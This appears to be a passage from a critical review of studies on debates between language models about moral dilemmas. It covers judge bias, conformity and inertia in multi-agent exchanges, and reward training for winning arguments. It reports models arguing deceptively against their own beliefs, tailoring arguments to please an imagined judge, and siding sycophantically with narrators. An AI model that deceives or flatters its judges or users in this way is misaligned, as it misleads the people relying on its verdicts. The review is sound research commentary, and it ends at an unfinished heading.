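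The researchers started with 300 questions, most of them moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times. The prompt required a clear, non-neutral stance in no more than 50 words. They treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model's answer changed, which left 145.

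In this experiment, a belief is therefore an answer that stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Carro and colleagues concede that the method is relatively weak. Their filter probably also removed many of the hardest cases, since a model is likely to waver on those. Some of the scenarios they use to illustrate moral norms are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications she doesn't have, or whether a judge should take a bribe.

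Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. The judge was a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Carro and colleagues compared simultaneous debate, where both models write at once, with sequential debate, where the second model answers the first and has the last word. In the simultaneous debates, each model defended both sides, and the judge read the arguments in both orders.

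Before a sequential debate, the researchers told the first model that the judge's outlook was opposed to its own belief, then let it choose a side. A model that put duty before retribution, for example, might be told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but seldom did so when they had no description of the judge. The real judge's prompt told it to be objective, so the debaters may have been tailoring their arguments to an outlook it did not have.

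The sequential format produced a strong order effect: in five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than the roughly 145 of 290 debates expected by chance. Having the last word may have helped, but so may the way sides were assigned. The researchers ran each sequential debate twice, so that each model opened once and chose its side. If both models chose the same side, the second speaker had to defend the other side both times. If they had also chosen it to please the imaginary judge, the second speaker was left with the side that the models themselves had thought right. A later experiment could separate the two explanations by making the second speaker defend each side equally often.

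To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected chance that the first wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The gap of 199 points gives o3 an expected win rate of about 76 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

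Debaters lost more often when they argued against their own beliefs, but a different model, GPT-5-chat, tended to rate those arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It compared pairs of arguments that one debater had written on the same question, one for its own belief and one against it, without being told which was which.

Carro and colleagues suggest that deceptive arguments are more elaborate because deception takes effort, though they doubt how far findings about human liars apply to language models. A simpler explanation is that the weaker side needs more defending. Someone who argues for taking a bribe has to find examples and evidence, while the opponent can point out that it is a bribe. Two different models did the judging, which also matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say which side was right, so it could reject a well-written case for a conclusion it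 found unacceptable.

Haiku's own views may also explain the persuasion result. On average, it chose the same side of a given question in 84.5 per cent of the simultaneous debates and 85.9 per cent of the sequential ones, whichever models were arguing. The four debaters also shared some priorities, such as putting obeying the law before keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted. If Haiku shares those priorities, a model that defends its own belief will usually be on the side that Haiku already favours. Carro and colleagues take their findings as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a judge that agrees with the debaters' original answers would produce much the same pattern.

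### Judges on questions that divide people

A judge with firm views is a bigger problem on questions that divide people, and *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) used questions of this kind. Its moral cases included 43 short stories. In one, doctors could save four patients from paraplegia by taking bone marrow from another patient, who would be paralysed instead. For each story, no more than 70 per cent of readers had chosen the same answer. Another 100 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conduct and ask whether they were in the wrong. The votes on these cases were evenly split.

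Five models each answered moral questions by agreeing, disagreeing or calling the question debatable. Each model also judged pairs of short arguments, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy judged, again with the option of a tie. The table shows the percentage of moral cases on which each model stayed neutral.

| Model | Stories: answering | Stories: comparing arguments | Stories: judging a debate | Reddit: answering | Reddit: comparing arguments | Reddit: judging a debate |
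|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 3 | 1 | 79 | 26 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 39 | 30 | 73 | 11 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 3 | 53 | 45 | 1 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 14 | 19 | 99 | 27 | 26 |

A model that called a question debatable when answering it usually picked a winner when judging. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality, which is true for most of these models. But being asked to choose between two texts seems to matter more than the debate itself, because the models had already lost most of their neutrality when they compared two short arguments with no debate. Relative to that baseline, the debates made little difference to some judges, made Claude 3.5 Haiku more decisive on the Reddit cases, and made Llama 3.1 8B far more willing to call a tie.

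Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie on only 3 per cent of the stories when it compared the two arguments directly, but it gave them equal scores on 60 per cent when it scored each one separately out of ten. Models also rarely stayed neutral unless the prompt offered neutrality as an option.

Radharapu and colleagues then kept the judge the same and changed the debaters. Averaged over all their datasets, which also covered politics, science and taste, Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge declared a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates, whichever model was arguing, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62 to 65 per cent. They infer that a judge keeps its original stance regardless of the debaters. The figures show only that its rate of ties stays about the same, which could happen even if the winning side changed. The averages also hide some variation on moral cases. When GPT-4o judged debates about the 43 stories, it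 declared a tie in 49 per cent of them with Llama 3.1 70B arguing but only 14 per cent with Mistral 7B.

A low rate of ties is not always a fault. Ruth has to act, and telling her that the question is debatable doesn't help her. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand on a question that divides people. The harm comes when someone takes a clear win to mean that the case was clear. These judges picked winners on questions where the human vote was evenly split, and the judges that most consistently took the same side were the worst at matching the spread of human answers. Anyone who uses a debate to settle a moral case should therefore report both the verdict and how often it changes over repeated runs.

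### An opponent that has to take the other option

An earlier experiment had no separate judge. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how firmly a model holds to a moral choice when another model attacks it. They used ChatGPT and the Chinese model Ernie to generate moral scenarios in Chinese, each with two options, and kept 472 after checking them by hand. They tested ChatGLM, Ernie, Gemini and ChatGPT, in versions now several generations old.

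The model under test chose an option and rated how firmly it held that choice from 1 to 3. The researchers told an opponent model to take the other option with maximum firmness and rebut the first model's reasons. In the next round, they told both models to rebut each other as forcefully as possible without changing position. They then asked the model under test to step out of the debate and choose again. The researchers assigned a side only to the opponent at the start, and the model under test in effect judged its own debate.

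Three of the models almost always stood by the choices they had rated 3. To interpret this, we need to know how often they would repeat a choice without a debate. Liu and colleagues asked each model the same questions three times and recorded how often all three answers matched. Two answers are less likely to differ by chance than three. If a model's repeated answers are independent and all three match with probability t, two should match with probability 1 − ⅔(1 − t). The last column of the table gives this probability.

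| Model | Choices rated 3 | Of those, kept after the debate | Same answer three times, no debate | Expected to match twice, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 12% | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| Ernie | 3% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini | 89% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 52% | 98% | 89% | 93% |

There is no sign that the rebuttals affected Ernie, Gemini or ChatGPT. ChatGLM kept its choice less often than would be expected from repeated questioning alone, so the opponent may have had some influence, but many of ChatGLM's changes were probably random. The comparison is rough because the repeated questions covered all choices, not only those rated 3. Liu and colleagues also report that models changed their minds much more often after choices they had rated 1. Only ChatGLM gave that rating with any frequency, so the figure for the other three rests on almost no cases.

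The paper links the Chinese models' lower firmness to a culture that values moderation. But Ernie was as steady as ChatGPT under attack, and ChatGLM's small size is enough to explain why its answers varied.

Standing firm is itself ambiguous, because it could come from good reasons, inertia or the earlier instruction not to change position. A model that has just spent a round defending its choice may favour it for that reason alone, as lawyers seem to favour their clients. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing some models the rebuttals without asking them to reply. The count also does not distinguish a model that sticks to telling the truth from one that sticks to a bad choice.

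A model's change of position is no easier to interpret. In one scenario, a lawyer finds evidence of a client's guilt. ChatGLM first argued for disclosing the evidence but ended up arguing for withholding it. Its final reason repeated ChatGPT's argument almost word for word, so it may have been persuaded or may only have copied the last text it read. The option letters did not match the reasons either. ChatGLM's first answer chose the letter for withholding the evidence but gave reasons to disclose it, so counting the letters would show a change in the wrong direction.

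A debate can change a model's reasons without changing its choice. In another scenario, a married lawyer has had an affair with a client. Gemini said both before and after the debate that he should confess to his wife, but afterward it added that he should cut off contact with the client, which neither option mentioned. One example proves little, but a measure of firmness would record no effect here because Gemini's choice stayed the same.

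### Does debate reward persuasion?

Critics object that debate rewards the more persuasive debater, who may not be right. Supporters can reply that the judge at least hears both cases, while someone who asks a single model for advice hears only one. The reading experiments support this reply, since Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But in those experiments the debater with the right answer could usually find a passage to quote, and a model arguing about Ruth has no passage that settles the matter.

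The debates that Carro and colleagues ran on contested questions also give the reply some support. Haiku's verdict depended less on who was talking when it heard both sides. It chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time in debates, compared with 77.7 per cent on average with a single consultant.

Unequal debaters remain a danger, because hearing both cases helps only if both are well made. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80 per cent of the time when one model came out ahead after both had argued each side. Such decisive results were rare. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 comparisons, and Carro and colleagues count 185 decisive trials. If a trial is one such comparison, nearly four in five ended level, usually because Haiku, the judge, preferred the same side whichever model defended it.

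So eloquence decided few of these debates, and it is reassuring that a verdict does not depend on which model speaks for which side. But the arguments themselves may not have changed Haiku's mind often. Carro and colleagues did not ask Haiku for its own answers beforehand, so nobody knows how many verdicts the debates changed. If Haiku gives too little weight to promises, the model that speaks for Ruth's friend will probably lose however well it argues.

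## A model rewarded for winning arguments about dilemmas

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small language model to argue better, which Carro and colleagues did not do. They had the model write several arguments about the same dilemma and rewarded the ones that beat the others. They hoped this training would also make the model judge better, and tested it on other kinds of moral cases.

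### Dilemmas that pass a logic test

The researchers took their dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, which supplied 88 of the 185 candidates, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, picked out the dilemmas and translated each into statements that are either true or false. One set of statements, P, describes the situation. Two others, D₁ and D₂, each express a duty. A logic solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

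- P and D₁ can be true together
- P and D₂ can be true together
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together

In Ruth's case, P would include the fact that she cannot be in two places at once. She can meet her friend or help the victims, but not both, so the case passes. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The test was meant to remove cases with an easy compromise, which a model could propose instead of arguing about which duty is stronger.

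The solver checks only the translation, not the story. The larger model's instructions contained a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. Its premise is that the child is starving, the man has no legal way to get food, and he has stolen the bread. The first duty is that if the child is starving, the bread is stolen, and the second is that the bread is not stolen. The example fails the second condition because the premise already includes the theft. It passes without that line, but it would also pass if the man had plenty of money. The first duty is written as a duty to steal, when the man's real duty is to feed the child. The instructions also recommended opposite statements for conflicting values, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that the scenes were real dilemmas.

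The translation also makes every duty absolute. On Ross's account, a stronger duty can outweigh Ruth's promise, but the promise still counts. The translated statements cannot express this. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that weighted constraints could help. As it stands, the solver can confirm that Ruth has to choose, but it cannot determine which duty should prevail.

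### Eight answers and fifty-six comparisons

The model they trained, Gemma-4 E4B, has about 4.5 billion effective parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It argued each dilemma under five ethical frameworks:

- Kantian deontology, which asks what duty requires whatever the consequences
- utilitarianism, which asks what would produce the most well-being
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
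- care ethics, which starts from people's needs and relationships
- social contract theory, which asks what rules people could agree to live under

This made 780 prompts, each calling for a clear recommendation. The researchers assigned the framework but left the verdict open. Two Kantian answers about Ruth could both recommend that she keep her promise and compete only on the quality of their arguments.

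The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which make 28 pairs. The same model then judged every pair twice, once in each order. It considered 15 criteria, grouped under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (roughly, whether the argument helps to resolve the issue and meets likely objections), and chose the better argument overall. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers scored the pair as a tie.

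A smaller example shows how these results become a reward. Suppose the model writes three answers about Ruth. The judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but between A and C it prefers whichever comes first, so they tie. The researchers give each answer a strength, s, such that the chance of answer i beating answer j is:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1, which allows for ties. If ν is 2, the strengths that best fit these results are about 0.63 for A, 0 for B and −0.63 for C. The study also pulls the strengths towards a neutral value so that an unbeaten answer does not get an infinite score, but this example omits this step.

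Judges often favour long answers, so the researchers subtract 0.30 for each standard deviation by which an answer exceeds its group's average length. If A is one standard deviation longer than average, B is average and C is one shorter, their rewards are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. The last step subtracts the average reward of the other answers:

A's advantage = 0.33 − (0 − 0.33)/2 ≈ 0.50

B's advantage is 0 and C's is about −0.50. Training then makes the wording of A more likely and the wording of C less likely. Whether A gave Ruth the right advice affects the calculation only through the judge's preference.

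### How well the judge agreed with people

To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. The pairs came from the 30,497 arguments in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). When the untrained model preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 55.0 per cent where people had little or no preference to 93.3 per cent where their preference was strongest. On a third of the pairs, the model called a tie or changed its preference when the order was reversed. The 31B model agreed with people slightly more often, at 80.4 per cent, and left only 10.7 per cent of pairs undecided.

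These figures support the claim that the judge recognises what people call a good argument. However, according to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), raters counted an argument as high quality if someone preparing a speech would be likely to use it as it stood, and a speechwriter can want a good argument for a bad conclusion. People also wrote all the rated arguments, and nobody rated the ones that the model produced in training.

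### What training changed

The model saw every prompt twice. The second time, its answers used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "although" less often. In an early Kantian answer about execution, it explained that people have unconditional worth because they are rational agents who can give themselves the moral law. In a later one, it said that "we must move beyond sentimentality". The change appeared under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in the Kantian answers, so the model seems to have learned a style of giving verdicts rather than a particular doctrine.

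Its answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it cannot stop all eight from getting longer together.

The researchers then tested the model on three existing sets of cases. The table gives percentages before and after training, along with results for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

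| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Hedged advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
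| Picks the fable's original moral | 56.5 | 53.4 | no comparable run | no comparable run |

The first measure uses cases from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Each case offers two actions, and in the 680 ambiguous cases neither is clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Training more than halved the share of verdicts that changed when the two actions swapped places. Some of these changes were probably random. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that a model may be morally inconsistent if it has a recognisable reason. The order of two options is not such a reason, so the fall is an improvement. The trained model does not seem to be overlooking the conflict, because it called these cases ambiguous slightly more often than before (19.1 against 16.0 per cent).

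The next three measures come from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models flatter people who ask them for advice. In one pair of posts, the first narrator refuses to help their mother after she says "you know nothing", and the second narrator is the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o told both that they were not in the wrong. The 11 models tested in *ELEPHANT* did this in 48 per cent of pairs, so the 45.3 per cent here is typical, and training barely changed it.

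The exact rate is doubtful because GPT-4o wrote the second version of each conflict. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 per cent of these rewritten posts had lost important details, and that counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points. If a rewrite left out the detail that put the second narrator in the wrong, a model could reasonably clear both narrators. This problem matters less for the comparison before and after training, because both measurements used the same posts.

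*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that siding with both narrators also requires inconsistent moral judgements. The contrast in the title *Consistency Is Not Validity* is therefore slightly misleading, because training made the model's verdicts more consistent when the options swapped places but hardly more consistent when the other party told the story.

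The figures for hedging and framing need more caution, because each model scored its own replies. Accepting the user's framing means taking a questionable assumption for granted, such as that a brother's business ought to pay someone for looking after their own mother. The 31B model found this in 54.3 per cent of replies before training and 58.6 per cent after, while hedging fell from 11.2 to 0.6 per cent. The small model had found accepted framing in 5.2 per cent of the untrained model's replies. Each change has the same direction under both scorers, but neither scorer's percentages are reliable. Less hedging is not always better, since a narrator who leaves out half the story may need a cautious reply.

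In the last measure, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), models pick the moral of each of 709 fables from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her to be grateful that she got her head out unharmed. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe this as their only test with unambiguous moral correctness. However, the correct answer is the moral that came with the fable, except where Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced an outdated one. The fall of 3.1 points suggests that the model became slightly worse at working out the point of a story, which is quite different from judging whether Ruth should stop.

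### Four examples in the prompt

Training was not necessary for the gain in stability. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict even less often when the options swapped places, and it sided with both narrators much less. The researchers had chosen examples that discouraged siding with the narrator, so the second result is better evidence that the model can follow a pattern than that it weighed the two accounts. The examples also had drawbacks. Of 587 clear cases, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian, the model called 32 irresolvable, up from 5. It also accepted the user's framing far more often.

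Random examples cut order-related changes in the model's verdicts to 4.3 per cent, but the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4 per cent of replies and called 103 of the clear cases irresolvable. Anyone who checked only whether its verdicts stayed the same after reordering would have rated it above the trained model.

### Did the novels or the hidden reasoning matter?

The model writes out reasoning before its visible answer. In the main run, the researchers rewarded only the wording of the answer and did not adjust the reasoning directly. They repeated the training twice, with one change each time. In one run they also adjusted the reasoning, and in the other they replaced the novels with dilemmas that a model had invented.

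Both runs kept the gain in stability, and both sided with the narrator more than the main run did, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Adjusting the reasoning recovered 2.1 points on the fables but increased acceptance of the user's framing by 5.8 points. The invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes in style, nearly as strongly, so Victor Hugo's prose was not responsible for them. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences between the runs are hard to interpret.

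The reward itself is a more likely cause of the new style. Among the stylistic features that changed consistently across the runs, the use of words such as "must" and "should" was most strongly linked to winning. On the model's own answers, the judge's overall choice followed its rating of dialectic most closely and its rating of rhetoric least, so its choices did not simply reflect a preference for polish.

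De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the user's account is the easiest premise to start from. They did not test whether the tendency to reach a verdict and the tendency to accept the user's account grow together during training. The task may also have contributed, because every prompt presented the situation as settled and asked what to do about it, so the model had little chance to learn that a narrator can be wrong.

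### Competing answers that never meet

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, each agent can attack what the other has just said. Here, the judge compared two finished essays, so if all eight answers accepted the same doubtful premise, none was at a disadvantage. In a debate between the mother and her child, a model speaking for the child would have a reason to challenge the mother's account. Training with such an opponent might make a model less likely to accept the narrator's framing, though the study provides no evidence either way.

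The result is more informative about the judge. A developer who trains debaters to win needs a judge, and may choose one because it agrees with people about which arguments are good. This judge agreed with people fairly well, but rewarding its preferences still did not produce better moral judgement on these tests. A stronger or independent judge might give a different result, since the small model judged its own work in every run. The 31B model is an obvious candidate because it was much less sensitive to order.

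Training also made the model steadier at choosing between actions but less steady at choosing between arguments. When it judged the human-written pairs, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training. Its agreement with people hardly changed on the pairs it could decide both before and after training. A panel that uses one model as both debater and judge would therefore need to test it separately in each role.

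## One thousand everyday disputes judged by two or three models

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen of the University of California, Berkeley, measured how often, and under what conditions, models change their verdicts in an open exchange, where they are free to do so. They called the exchanges "deliberation" in the title of an earlier workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, and "debate" in the new title. The models had no assigned sides in either version.

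### Disputes that divided the commenters

The cases come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where a narrator describes a quarrel and commenters decide who was in the wrong. They can choose among five verdicts:

- the narrator is at fault
- the other party is at fault
- both are at fault
- neither is at fault
- the story leaves out something that would settle the question

In one post, a 17-year-old writes that his father has discovered a grown-up daughter from a college fling. She and her own small daughter keep coming to stay, and everyone but the narrator is delighted. He tells his father that she is probably after money and refuses to spend time with them. Claude and GPT-4.1 both judged the narrator to be at fault, so their exchange ended after one round.

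The researchers collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. They sorted up to 100 comments on each post by verdict and measured how widely the verdicts were spread, using entropy. If pᵢ is the share of comments that give verdict i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A thread scores 0 if its comments are unanimous, 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts, and 1.5 if half back one verdict and a quarter back each of two others. The researchers kept the 1,000 posts with the highest scores, which favoured disputes with many competing verdicts over those with two equal camps. Some of this disagreement is mild, since a commenter who blames only the narrator and another who blames both parties agree that the narrator did something wrong.

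When commenters are this divided, their most common verdict is a weak standard for judging the models. The researchers measured how often the models agreed, how often they changed their verdicts and which values they cited. They did not score the verdicts as right or wrong.

The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which reasons at length before answering. Each model had to choose one verdict and explain it in no more than two paragraphs. From the second round on, it also had to respond to the other model's points. The models were instructed to treat finding the correct verdict as the "number one priority" and not to adopt an incorrect one just to agree. An exchange ended when all the models agreed, or after four rounds.

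The researchers had the models in each of the three pairs answer simultaneously. They also had the models answer in turn, in both orders for each pair and in all six orders for the three models together. They ran 1,000 disputes in each of these 15 set-ups, for a total of 15,000 exchanges.

### Answering at the same time

In the simultaneous version, the two models read each other's answers only between rounds. The table gives percentages of the 1,000 disputes. A model counts as having revised if it changed its first verdict at any point.

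| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT-4.1 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

The three published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103, so at least one of them must be wrong.

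The revision rates understate how readily some models gave way, because they include disputes where the two models agreed at once and had no chance to revise. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 339 disputes. Claude revised its verdict in 83 per cent of these and GPT-4.1 in 9 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464. Gemini revised its verdict in 89 per cent of these and GPT-4.1 in only six, or 1 per cent.

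So when GPT-4.1 and another model reached agreement through discussion, the other model had usually switched to GPT-4.1's first verdict. Gemini did so in at least 284 of the 290 disputes it settled with GPT-4.1 after the first round, and Claude did so in at least 214 of 245.

Revising did not always bring agreement. In at least 122 disputes, Gemini changed its first verdict but still disagreed with GPT-4.1. Claude and Gemini both revised in at least 170 of their exchanges. Two models that revise at the same time can swap verdicts and still disagree.

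GPT-4.1's firmness affected who got the blame. In its two sets of first-round answers, it blamed the other party in 79 and 85 per cent of disputes, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51 to 56 per cent. GPT-4.1 put the narrator alone at fault in only about 4 per cent, and Gemini did so in about a third. GPT-4.1 and Gemini must therefore have ended up agreeing in blaming the other party in at least 669 disputes, although Gemini's first verdicts had blamed the other party in only 509. These figures don't show whether the verdicts got better or worse, but Cheng and colleagues found that models often side with whoever tells the story, which is a reason to be suspicious when a panel moves towards the narrator's side.

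The researchers also asked each model to judge every dispute alone, three times. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave much the same mix of verdicts as before. Gemini blamed the other party in only 26 to 27 per cent of disputes, about half as often as in the first round of an exchange, when it had not yet read anything from its partner. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that Gemini is sensitive to being told that it is in a debate. However, the solo prompt also defined some of the verdicts more fully and asked for a single paragraph in a fixed data format. Comparisons between a panel and a single model should keep these details the same, because otherwise an effect of the prompt may look like an effect of discussion.

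The researchers ran each set-up only once to save money. They expect the overall percentages to be fairly reliable but warn that verdicts on individual disputes could change on another run. Even before GPT-4.1 had read either partner's answer, its rate of blaming the other party differed by six points between its two pairings, so differences of a few points between set-ups deserve little weight.

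### Answering in turn

GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude much more often when the models took turns and GPT-4.1 answered second. Nearly 90 per cent of these exchanges ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66 per cent when neither model could see the other's answer. Gemini also agreed in the first round in roughly 90 per cent of disputes when it answered second, whichever model it followed.

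Claude, by contrast, disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its answer. When Claude answered second, only 40 per cent of exchanges ended in the first round, compared with 66 per cent when it had not seen GPT-4.1's answer. The researchers do not discuss this comparison. Claude may have found faults in GPT-4.1's reasons that it would not otherwise have thought about, or having an answer to respond to may have encouraged it to differ.

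GPT-4.1 is the firmest model when both models answer at once, but one of the most easily led when it answers second. This is because answering at once means it gives a verdict before reading the other model's, and it then tends to repeat its own. When it answers second, it reads the other verdict first and has no earlier one of its own to repeat. Whoever sets the speaking order therefore has a lot of influence over whether GPT-4.1 leads or follows the other model.

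When all three models answered in turn, nearly every dispute ended in consensus. When Claude went first, almost 90 per cent of exchanges ended after one round, whichever model went second. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the panel blamed the other party in over 70 per cent of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second. A likely reason is that Claude could then disagree before Gemini had sided with GPT-4.1.

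One published exchange shows how a consensus can form. A British man is saving for a new house and refuses to spend the money on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, which his girlfriend calls a dealbreaker. Gemini goes first and blames the girlfriend. Claude answers that neither is at fault because they want different things, and GPT-4.1 agrees with Claude.

Gemini keeps its verdict in the second round. In the third, it accepts that the girlfriend is entitled to her priorities, which ought to reduce the blame, but its verdict changes to blaming both of them because the man could have looked harder for a compromise. In the fourth, it finds neither at fault and calls this "reverting", although it had never given that verdict before.

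Gemini's final reasons are good, and Claude had made the main point in the first round. But Gemini blamed both parties before reaching its final verdict, which looks more like a search for middle ground than a response to an argument. The record of verdicts shows a consensus after four rounds, just as it would if the argument had persuaded Gemini.

### Putting numbers on inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the exchanges in order to separate a model's habit of repeating itself from its habit of following others. It gives each possible verdict v a score:

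S(v) = θ + φ + α × (1 if the model gave v in the last round, otherwise 0) + γ_prev × n_prev + γ_within × n_within

The chance that the model gives v is then:

P(v) = e^S(v) / (sum of e^S over all five verdicts)

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ is the model's general preference for v across all disputes. GPT-4.1, for example, often blames the other party.
- φ is how strongly the particular dispute invites v, whichever model is answering.
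- α is inertia, the extra pull of the verdict that the model gave in the round before.
- γ_prev is conformity to earlier rounds, and n_prev is how often v appeared in them.
- γ_within is conformity within a round, and n_within is how many models have already given v in the current round. When all the models answer at once, n_within is always zero.

The estimates are easier to read as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. GPT-4.1's odds ratio for conformity within a round is 8.68. Suppose that, with no earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 has a 20 per cent chance of finding neither party at fault in the Disneyland dispute. If another model has just given that verdict, the odds rise to 0.25 × 8.68 = 2.17, which is a chance of 2.17/3.17, or 68 per cent. Claude's odds ratio is only 1.05, so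 seeing the same verdict would raise its chance from 20 to 21 per cent.

| Influence on the model | Odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 gave this verdict last round | 8.27 | 67% | 89% |
| Claude gave this verdict last round | 4.49 | 53% | 82% |
| Gemini gave this verdict last round | 2.83 | 41% | 74% |
| Another model has just given it, GPT-4.1 answering | 8.68 | 68% | 90% |
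| Another model has just given it, Claude answering | 1.05 | 21% | 51% |
| Another model has just given it, Gemini answering | 5.21 | 57% | 84% |

Inertia and conformity can also favor different verdicts. Suppose GPT-4.1 blamed the other party last round and Claude has just answered that neither is at fault. Inertia multiplies the weight of GPT-4.1's old verdict by 8.27, and conformity multiplies the weight of Claude's by 8.68, so the two effects nearly cancel out. If Claude were in the same position, inertia would outweigh conformity by about four to one.

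Conformity to earlier rounds is weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.47 for Claude, 1.29 for GPT-4.1 and 1.01 for Gemini. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether n_prev includes the model's own earlier verdicts or only those of the others. For example, suppose Claude and its partner keep repeating opposite verdicts in a simultaneous exchange. If n_prev counts only the partner's verdicts, Claude's preference for its own falls from about 3 to 1 in the second round to 1.4 to 1 in the fourth. If n_prev counts both models' verdicts, the repetitions cancel out and the preference stays at about 4.5 to 1.

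Controlling what each model can read would help. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* does this. In one version, the agents see only what others have contributed in the current round. In another, they see the earlier rounds in full, and in a third, they do not interact.

The inertia estimates have another weakness. The statistical model accounts for each language model's general preferences and each dispute's general character, but not for how a particular language model judges a particular dispute. If GPT-4.1 would blame the girlfriend every time someone asked it afresh, its repeated verdict would count as inertia even though its earlier answer had not influenced it.

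Stable views seem to explain part of the result. GPT-4.1's solo verdicts matched its first-round verdicts in 85 to 87 per cent of disputes, Claude's in 71 to 78 per cent and Gemini's in 53 to 54 per cent, the same ranking as for inertia. But stable views cannot explain all of it. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 13 to 15 per cent of disputes when asked again from scratch. When it disagreed with Gemini, it changed in only 1 per cent, even though it had up to three chances and had read an argument against its verdict. Having its own earlier answer in front of it seems to have made it less likely to change.

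Similarly, a model with a high conformity estimate may have been persuaded by good reasons rather than blindly following the others, since each model read the others' reasons along with their verdicts. To separate persuasion from blind conformity, researchers could show a model only the verdicts in some exchanges and only the reasons in others.

### Telling the models to persuade or to agree

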